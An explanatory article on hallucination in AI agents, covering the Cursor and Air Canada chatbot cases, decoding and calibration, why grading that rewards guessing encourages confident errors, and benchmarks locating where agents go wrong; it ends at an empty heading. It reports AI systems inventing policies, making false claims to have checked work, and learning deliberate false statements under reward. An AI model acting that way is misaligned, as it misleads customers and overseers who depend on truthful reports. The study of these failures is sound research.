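# Hallucination in deployed AI agents: semantic entropy, source checks and human review

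## What a deployed agent is and what counts as a hallucination

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as search, databases or code and acting on what they return. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and do research. A hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. A chatbot's hallucination usually does harm only if a reader believes it, but an agent can act on its own false statement before anyone reads it. Companies that use agents therefore need to notice such statements in time, check them against a more reliable source, and send the doubtful ones to a person.

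In April 2025 some users of Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor from the startup Anysphere, found that the program logged them out whenever they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support. The reply, signed "Sam", said the logouts were policy and that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature" (quoted by eWeek from a since-deleted Reddit post). Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was a bot. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the story spread quickly among developers and that some cancelled their subscriptions. The company corrected the claim three hours after the Reddit post, according to *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025). The logouts were apparently caused by a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Slashdot's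 *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, an excerpt from The Register, adds that the company refunded the developer who raised the problem and began labelling AI replies in support email.

Sam was barely an agent, since no published account describes it doing more than writing email. Amr Awadallah, whose company Vectara sells tools against hallucination, told Goldman that the incident was not the fault of an autonomous agent completing tasks. It was the customers who acted on the emails, by cancelling. If the bot had also had a tool for closing sessions, it might have enforced the rule it had made up.

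In an earlier Canadian case, a company had to pay damages for its chatbot's false answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on which the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for a little over $1,600, applied for the refund and did not get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers found negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. He read the airline's defence as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable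 submission". He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It is uncertain whether the false answer was a hallucination, though people often cite it as one, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves open whether the chatbot used AI at all.

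### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called a decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of twenty tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run. Generating text this way does not involve looking up facts unless the surrounding software adds a search.

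The decoder usually chooses the next token by sampling, which means drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. The software divides each token's score z by the temperature T before applying softmax, so the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over the whole vocabulary.

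*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) includes a medical question that shows how this affects an answer. The cancer drug sotorasib targets G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Asked for the drug's target under identical instructions, a model sometimes answered G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D, a different mutation. Suppose the model has written everything up to the last letter and only two candidates matter, "C" and "D", with invented scores of 2 and 1.

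| Temperature | Chance of "C" (right) | Chance of "D" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% |

At temperature 1, a model asked the same question ten times has about a 4 percent chance of answering "C" every time. A user who asks once sees only one answer, which reads just as fluently when it is wrong.

At temperature zero the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, so the same question should, "at least theoretically", produce the same answer (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). But in tests reported in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs to exact repeats about a quarter of the time, and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth. Both are small models from 2024, and these rates may not apply to newer ones, but the cause is more general. Computers round when they add, so the order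 of the additions slightly changes the total, and on servers that process many requests in one batch, that order depends on the shape of the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes the changed answers to these rounding differences, since a change in the last digit can swap the top two tokens when their scores nearly tie.

When the decoder samples, the same rounding noise again matters most when no token is clearly the most probable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8, a range that includes both letters in the Sotorasib example at temperature 1. Variation between answers therefore carries some information about how concentrated the model's probabilities were. Semantic entropy uses this information by measuring how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

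### From an answer to an action

An agent puts this token generator inside a loop. The software around the model assembles a context from the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and a list of available tools. The model reasons in text about what to do and writes, for example, a request to look up an order. The software recognises the request as a tool call, runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or a rule stops the loop. The full record of reasoning, actions and results is the agent's trajectory.

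Hydari and Iqbal illustrate the loop with a support agent that can look up customers, check whether they qualify for a refund, issue credits and pass a case to a person. Given the same customer message, the agent may start by asking a clarifying question in one run, checking the account in another and recommending escalation in a third. A small difference in sampled tokens can be enough to make the runs diverge, because the software turns the tokens into an action and every later step starts from that action's result. Fixing the random-number generator's seed often makes a single model call repeatable, but runs can still differ because a database row may change or a web service may time out between them.

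The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop but emphasizes that the agent has no direct access to the true state of the world. The agent works from a "belief state", an internal picture that it updates after each action and observation. The survey applies the word hallucination to any fictitious or erroneous operation in reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication between agents. That definition seems too broad to be very useful for detection, since a badly ordered plan and an invented refund policy call for different remedies. It is clearer to reserve the word for false content and treat a wrong action as a possible consequence. The survey is right, though, that false content can appear before the final answer. For example, an agent may write in its notes that a payment went through when the tool returned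 an error, and nobody will see that note unless they open the trajectory.

### Kinds of false statement

Farquhar and colleagues call errors like answering "G12D" instead of "G12C" confabulations. Such an answer is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that whether it appears depends on an irrelevant detail such as the random seed. The same question may get the right answer on another run, so a user who receives "G12C" has a correct answer from an unreliable process.

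Other wrong answers stay the same when the question is repeated. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training data may repeat it every time, so asking again only adds false reassurance. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. To test for it, they take the model's temperature-zero answer, draw fifteen more at temperature 0.5, and compare all sixteen by entailment. One statement entails another if its being true makes the other true, and two answers that entail each other share a meaning. A wrong answer is a self-consistent error if all sixteen answers share one meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

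The line between confabulation and self-consistent error depends partly on how many samples are drawn. A model that gives the same wrong answer 90 percent of the time would still produce fifteen matching samples in about one case in five (0.9 to the fifteenth power is 0.21). The two are better thought of as ends of a scale, with many real errors in between.

A departure from a supplied document is judged against that document rather than against the world. Farquhar and colleagues quote an older definition of hallucination that covers content that is nonsensical or "unfaithful to the provided source content". Lin and colleagues report that the literature distinguishes factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with what the user provided. A support agent that accurately summarises an outdated policy manual is faithful but wrong, and it could give the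 current rule only by departing from the manual. Such departures may be arbitrary or stable from one sample to the next, so this category overlaps with the others.

Deliberate deception can arise when training rewards a model for an outcome that false statements help to bring about. The model can then learn to make such statements even where it would otherwise have answered correctly. Farquhar and colleagues, who put the word "lies" in quotation marks, distinguish this from confabulation, as they do learned misconceptions and systematic failures of reasoning. The distinction depends on what caused the false statement, which a reader cannot determine from the finished sentence alone.

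The Cursor case is hard to classify for a similar reason. Marcus Merrell of the testing firm Sauce Labs, quoted in eWeek, blamed both hallucination and non-deterministic results, which would suggest a confabulation. But The Register reported that more than one customer was told the logouts were expected, which points slightly towards a stable error. Without repeated samples from the same bot on the same question, we can't tell which it was.

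Some computer scientists and statisticians object to the word "hallucination" because it attributes a mind and senses to software that has neither. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this objection but keep the term because it is widely used and describes a real problem. Their own complaint is that it groups together errors with different mechanisms. The narrower term "confabulation" also comes from psychology and is open to the same criticism, but there is a test for confabulation.

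### Measuring confidence and detection

Calibration is how closely a model's stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers with 80 percent confidence and 80 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 55 are correct, it is overconfident, and a company that lets the agent act alone at that confidence level will get 45 errors per 100 answers instead of the 20 it planned for.

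A detector of wrong answers ranks answers by how suspect they are, so it needs a different measure, usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the detector orders all but 0.4 and 0.6 correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

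AUROC and calibration measure different things, so neither can replace the other. Halving every suspicion score leaves AUROC unchanged because the order stays the same, but it halves the error rate the scores imply. A model that reports 80 percent confidence on every question and is right on 80 percent of them is perfectly calibrated overall, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC also ignores how rare errors are. If 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong, a detector that flags 80 percent of the wrong answers and 20 percent of the right ones will give a reviewer 16 real errors and 196 false alarms.

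Cross-validation here means checking an answer against independent sources or other models, as it can in work on hallucination. In statistics, the term means fitting a model on part of a data set and testing it on the rest. Cross-validating Sam's reply would have meant looking for the one-device rule in Cursor's actual terms before the email went out.

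## Why language models state false things confidently

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were confabulations, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

In the paper, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech argue that learning from text makes some errors of this kind hard to avoid at first. They say later training could remove many of these errors, but they persist because developers compare models on tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

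### Why learning from text produces errors

A language model first learns to predict a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. A base model rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns that appear in every document. Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning a million of them doesn't help the model predict another person's.

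Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the generation of text with the task of judging whether a given response is valid. In the judging task, half the responses come from the training text, which they assume to be entirely true, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can serve as a judge. It accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong responses, and otherwise rejects it. A model that judges badly must then also generate badly:

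error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudgement) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. If |V| and |E| vary between questions, the theorem uses the largest |V| and the smallest |E|.

If a person's birthday never appeared in training, a model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, setting aside the answer "I don't know". This is just under the threshold of 1/364, based on the 364 wrong dates, so the model rejects every date. It is correct about the wrong dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so it misjudges half the test. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, about the error rate expected from picking a date at random. For Einstein's birthday, the model puts nearly all its probability on the right date and judges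 every date correctly. The bound then falls below zero, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

The bound includes the term δ because some models never make errors, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything. To calculate δ, take all the responses that the model classifies as valid and find the difference between their share of the training text and their share of the model's output. For the model that always abstains, a single response makes up all of the output but very little of the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound does not rule out an error rate of zero.

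Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it minimises the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of −log(probability) over the training text, so it is high when the model gives real text a low probability. If δ were far from zero, scaling the probabilities of all accepted responses up or down would reduce the loss, and training can usually find such a simple adjustment. This means that a good base model makes errors because it is calibrated. The argument applies to any system that fits the distribution of its training text, including systems that don't generate one token at a time.

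### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues relate the expected error rate to the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. They build on an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds caught so far are the only ones of their species, roughly a fifth of the next catch will belong to new species. Likewise, if 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text concern someone whose birthday appears only once, about 20 percent of new birthday questions will concern someone whose birthday does not appear at all. A calibrated base model can only guess at those birthdays, and nearly every guess will be wrong.

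The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and the term containing it, which allows for chance in the sample, matters a good deal when N is small. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, 364 wrong dates and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18 percent for 100 million examples and under 8 percent for a million. For ten thousand, the bound guarantees no minimum. The researchers also prove that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so for large N the bound is nearly as tight as it could be.

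These results rest on the strong assumptions that the training text contains no errors, that the questions put to the model come from the same distribution as those in the text, and that each answer is random, independent of the others and expressible in only one way. The model would probably do worse if the training text contained errors or if answers could be phrased in several ways. The independence assumption is more doubtful for practical questions, because many facts are partly predictable. For example, a model that has read a hundred software licences can make a fair guess at what the next one permits.

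The argument also has difficulty with what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on an earlier version of the argument by Kalai and Vempala, notes that the earlier framework has no semantic notion of truth. By that framework's definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it can produce statements that Wikipedia does not contain. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors but assumes that all training text is valid. Its theorem therefore does not cover misconceptions that a model picks up from its training text, which are one source of self-consistent errors. Kalai and colleagues discuss these misconceptions only informally, as "garbage in, garbage out".

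Other errors come from the model rather than the data. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, so it has no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Better models can remove errors like this one, but reasoning can't recover facts missing from the training data, such as a person's birthday.

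### How grading rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers turn a base model into an assistant through further stages, together known as post-training, in which they can also teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think this has had limited success because most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

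"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. The table applies this rule to an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right.

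| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula makes it 3.)

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong. The second model wins 76 to 70 on accuracy, so a developer who chose on that basis would pick it despite its 24 false answers. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the second model's score falls to 4 and the first model's stays at 70.

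Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses on a scale, but it may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair response that contains hallucinations. One of the nine, SWE-bench, measures whether a model's changes to a piece of software pass a set of tests. It is the closest of the ten to an agent's work, and an agent that says it can't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken fix.

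Human exams have long penalised wrong answers, and some hallucination benchmarks already do the same. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question also state the confidence threshold above which a model should answer, and that established benchmarks adopt this practice. Without a stated threshold, harsher penalties favour more cautious models, so no model is best in general. With a stated threshold, a single model can adjust by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds that figure. They call this behavioural calibration, and a tester can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

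### What later training does to calibration

The best-known evidence that post-training can harm calibration comes from GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. A paper by Kalai and colleagues reprints two OpenAI charts that compare the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions with how often it was right. The probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards outputs according to a score, and less closely afterwards. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, co-author Vempala says that post-training destroys calibration. He and his colleagues write more cautiously in the paper that base models are often calibrated, while post-trained models may depart from the cross-entropy objective that leads to calibration.

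Training that rewards only right answers could make a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and these are their true chances of being right. If it samples its answer, it will be right 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always chooses the first answer, it will be right 60 percent of the time, so the reward favours moving all the probability to that answer. The model becomes more accurate, but its output no longer reflects the 40 percent chance that it is wrong. Repeated samples will then agree more than they should, which is a problem for any detector that relies on disagreement between them.

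More recent work suggests that the damage depends on what the reward is for. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had six open models decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. The researchers measured what each model could solve by having it try each problem five times. Without training, the models tended to take on problems they could not solve. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, scored 0.51 for its decisions on mathematics problems, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives both decisions equal weight. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions raised this score to 0.80 without reducing the model's ability to solve the problems.

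Training the models to reproduce only the correct label, "solve" or "delegate", worked much worse. On average the models kept only about a third of their original performance in mathematics and a fifth in science. So a developer can train a model to recognise its limits, but a careless method may also reduce what the model can do. The largest of the six models had 14 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how well the results apply to the much larger models behind most commercial agents.

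### Why fluent wording is a poor guide

A language model can sound sure of a fact it doesn't have, because it learns grammar and tone from patterns that recur throughout its training text, and it can learn these almost perfectly without learning the fact. This misleads people, who often rely on hesitation or vagueness to tell when a speaker is unsure. Grading also encourages exact answers, because a test that asks for a date gives a point for "September 30" if it is right and none for "sometime in autumn". Cursor's invented one-device rule was similarly exact.

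The probabilities that a model gives its own tokens are somewhat more informative, but they are still a weak guide to whether an answer is correct. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, which answered 30 percent correctly, got 51 percent wrong and declined the rest. The average probability per token was about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in all other responses, including refusals, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. The five confabulations with the highest averages were all at about 0.95, above the average for correct answers. Refusals also often had high probabilities, because "I don't have that information" is a very predictable sentence once the model has begun it. Token probability largely measures how predictable the wording is, which can be high even when the claim is false.

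Asking a model how sure it is does not solve this problem by itself, because the answer is also generated text and means little until training connects it to the model's actual rate of success. Yang and colleagues found that instructions alone did not produce reliable self-assessment in the models they tested, so they turned to training. Kalai and colleagues add that an accurate statement of confidence can sound absurd, such as being 1/365 certain of a birthday.

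### Known names and suppressed refusals

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside models for what determines whether they answer or decline. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Some components indicated whether the model recognised a person or thing as one it could recall facts about. By strengthening or weakening these, the researchers could make a model refuse questions about well-known entities or invent details about unknown ones. The autoencoders were trained on a base model, but the components also affected refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism.

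Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time. A circuit that makes the model say it lacks the information is active by default. When a question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this circuit and the model answers. The model did not recognise the name Michael Batkin, so the circuit stayed active and the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin played chess.

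The same error can occur without any intervention when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. Its known-entity features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer once the researchers suppressed them far enough. The familiarity of the name suppresses the refusal, which helps explain why a false answer can come without hedging. Support bots seem especially exposed to such errors, because the model may well be familiar with the company's name but not with a particular policy.

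It is still unclear how far this account extends to other models, or even to most questions put to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation on short, simple prompts, that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools, and that tracing a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests that the account leaves out other parts of the mechanism.

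In Kazei's results for Qwen3-1.7B, all 147 refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The model never declined any of 153 obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. When asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong actor (the winner was Rod Steiger). This model seems to have refused more because a question involved a recent date than because it lacked the fact. When it confabulated, it appeared to be trying to answer as it ordinarily would, but without the fact.

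Kazei could also adjust the model's internal state so that every reply began with the words of a refusal, but only about a third of these replies actually declined the question, and the rest went on to answer it. The opposite adjustment turned most refusals into confabulations and left correct answers unchanged. The decision to start answering therefore appears to be at least partly separate from the knowledge needed to answer well.

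### How often current models answer wrongly

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. This prominent benchmark penalises wrong answers and has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and an abstention scores zero. In the terms used by Kalai and colleagues, this is a threshold of 0.5, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is better than even. The resulting index runs from −100 to 100.

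Gemini 4 Carbon leads the newest Artificial Analysis standings with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. GPT-6 Astra had earlier led with 44. In the spring 2026 standings, the best score was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis reported that this model answered 55 percent of the questions correctly.

If every response counts as right, wrong or abstained, the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the percentages wrong and abstained can be worked out from the index and the accuracy. If a model's accuracy was not among the three highest, the third-highest figure is its upper limit. The last column gives the hallucination rate as the company defines it, which is wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined. The derived figures may be a few points off because of rounding.

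| Model and setting | Index | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 44 | at most 65% | at most 21% | at least 14% | at most 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% | at most 53% |
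| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | at most 66% | at most 12% | at least 22% | at most 35% |

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Fable 5.1 each got about 22 percent of the questions wrong, but Fable has the higher rate because it answered more of the others correctly and so abstained on fewer. The share of given answers that are wrong is a better guide to whether to trust an answer. It is about 24 percent for Fable, 29 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 39 percent for GPT-5.5. A model can also have a very low hallucination rate and be of little use. The lowest rate in the standings that GPT-6 Astra led was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough that it probably abstained on most of the test.

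*OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that, in the spring results, GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers than its peers but also more wrong ones, and admitted ignorance less often. GPT-6 Astra, its successor at the top of OpenAI's range, did better on both counts. Its share of wrong answers was at least 16 points lower than GPT-5.5's, while its accuracy was no more than 8 points higher, so a good part of the drop in wrong answers must have come from abstaining more.

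The questions are hard and test a model's recall, so an agent that answers routine requests with a search tool should be wrong far less often. But many businesses would want a stricter threshold than 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, where each wrong answer loses nine points, Fable's 68 right and 22 wrong answers per 100 questions would score −130, while a model that never answered would score 0. Fable might well abstain more if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

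### Objections to the incentive account

Several researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable, which would mean that better grading could not eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of base models. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, passes sums to a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" will never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about their paper, also notes that models can abstain when uncertain. This is a valid reply to the claim of strict inevitability, but it is of little relevance to general assistants, because nobody would use one that knew only a fixed list. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work in which, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid responses.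 Avoiding each error may well make an assistant less useful.

OpenAI argues that better accuracy will not eliminate hallucination, because some questions have no available answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100 percent. Search leaves fewer questions on which a model has to guess, but when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing over admitting failure.

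It is unclear whether benchmark scoring causes this behaviour. Developers may not train on public benchmarks, and their own rewards may already penalise false statements. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy under the usual scoring, but they do not compare models trained under different scoring rules. In his talk, Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical". The experiment by Yang and colleagues provides some support, since changing the reward changed how well models estimated their own limits. The rise in abstention between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also fits the account, but the model changed in many other ways, and OpenAI might have increased abstention regardless of what the leaderboards measured.

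Even with the right incentives, a model can abstain at the right moments only if it has an internal signal that separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. The misfires in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that this signal is sometimes wrong, and the best training method of Yang and colleagues still left Qwen3-4B making the wrong choice on about 12 percent of mathematics problems. Kazei's comparison of three small models hints that training can strengthen the signal. Llama 3.2 3B had much more internal information about whether its answer would be correct than Qwen3-1.7B or Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3's developers had included a training stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly, while the published reports on the other two models describe nothing similar. This evidence is at best suggestive, because the comparison covers only three models and they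 differ in many other ways.

Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold stated in a benchmark is arbitrary, because the harm done by a wrong answer varies from one use to another, but they argue that an explicit threshold is still fairer than an unstated one. A company with a single agent can choose a threshold more easily, because it can often estimate its own costs. If a wrongly issued refund costs nine times what a correct one is worth, the agent should issue a refund on its own only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

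## How a false statement spreads through an agent's steps

An agent's own earlier text stays in its context, so if it writes something false early on, the later steps treat it as given.

An imaginary shop accepts returns within 30 days and uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer asks for a refund on some headphones. The agent doesn't look up the rule and writes in its plan that the shop accepts returns within 60 days. It then queries the order database, which correctly shows that the headphones were delivered 45 days ago. Since 45 is less than 60, the agent concludes that the customer qualifies and calls the refund tool, which pays out and returns "success". The agent then adds "refunded under the 60-day policy" to the customer's record, where another agent may read it next month.

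The only reasoning mistake is in the plan. The lookup was accurate, the comparison was right given the plan, and the refund tool worked, so a reviewer who looked at any of these steps alone would probably approve it. The "success" message looks like confirmation, but it means only that the payment went through.

### Where errors enter

The agent could also have gone wrong at other points, by finding an outdated policy page, counting the days wrongly, refunding the wrong order, or accepting the customer's claim that someone had promised 60 days. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts real cases in much the same way. Its benchmark contains 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, most of them running on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Of these, 443 count as hallucinated because they ended in a plausible but wrong answer, so the label covers arithmetic mistakes as well as invented facts.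 Human annotators sorted each into one of five categories, which divide into 14 subcategories.

Five commercial models were shown the whole trajectory and had to find the step where the error began. The last column of the table gives their average success rate.

| Where the error entered | Trajectories | Example | Step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 67 | The agent guessed in its plan that a paper's publisher was Elsevier | 27% |
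| Retrieval | 82 | It relied on a search snippet saying Sweden won no bronze medals at the 1956 Summer Olympics (Sweden won six) | 35% |
| Reasoning | 118 | It calculated the right decimal, then converted it to the wrong fraction | 55% |
| The user | 73 | It accepted a user's claim that a rockhopper penguin was a king penguin | 48% |
| Tool use | 103 | It made an unnecessary call to release a brake pedal | 12% |

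Liu and colleagues deliberately balanced the categories, so the counts don't show how common each kind of error is in practice. They also have no category for false notes like the one in the customer's record. Lin and colleagues would class that note as an error of memory, and it could mislead other agents long after the refund.

### Finding the step responsible

In AgentHallu, the responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding it in 41.1 percent of the hallucinated trajectories, compared with 8.7 percent for random guessing. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3 percent on trajectories of up to five steps to 23.9 percent on those of 11 or more. Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate, perhaps because a model has to keep track of what each call did to the environment. (The paper's text gives 11.6 percent as Gemini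 2.5 Pro's score on these errors, but its results table shows that this is the average of the five commercial models and that Gemini scored 14.6.)

In several of the paper's examples, the model picked the step that stated the wrong conclusion instead of the one that introduced the error. In the Elsevier case, Qwen3-32B picked step 4, where the agent named the publisher, but the annotators picked step 1, because the guess in the plan had biased the later searches. Showing GPT-5 the trajectory one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 32.7 to 42.7 percent, but used more than three times as many tokens.

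These scores probably understate how well models would do in ordinary use. Liu and colleagues had four models judge every trajectory and removed the trajectories on which all four agreed, which left the harder cases. Human annotators also found the task difficult and at first agreed on the responsible step only 78 percent of the time. The 13 models compared all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

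### How many failures begin with a false statement

There is little independent evidence on how often hallucination causes agents to fail. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest fault that led to failure in each of 95 failed runs, nearly all from two systems in which several agents work together on a question. In 26 percent of the runs, that fault was a fabrication, such as a claim to have checked something that no agent had checked. In another 11 percent, an agent misread or dropped an observation. If all of these also count as hallucination, it started at most 37 percent of the failures. In 42 percent, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information.

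Fabrication started 39 percent of failures in CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of specialised agents, but only 7 percent in Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and write code. A language model, Claude, classified the failures, and the researchers have not yet measured how well it agrees with human annotators on the type of fault. The estimate that fabrication starts a quarter to a third of failures is therefore rough for systems like these, and it may not apply to a company's support agent.

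Faults tended to enter early. In the two main systems, the median fault came 18 percent of the way through the run, which is around step five or six of a 30-step run. Fabrications took a median of five more steps to reach the final output, and misread observations took 8.5.

### Why later steps often fail to correct the error

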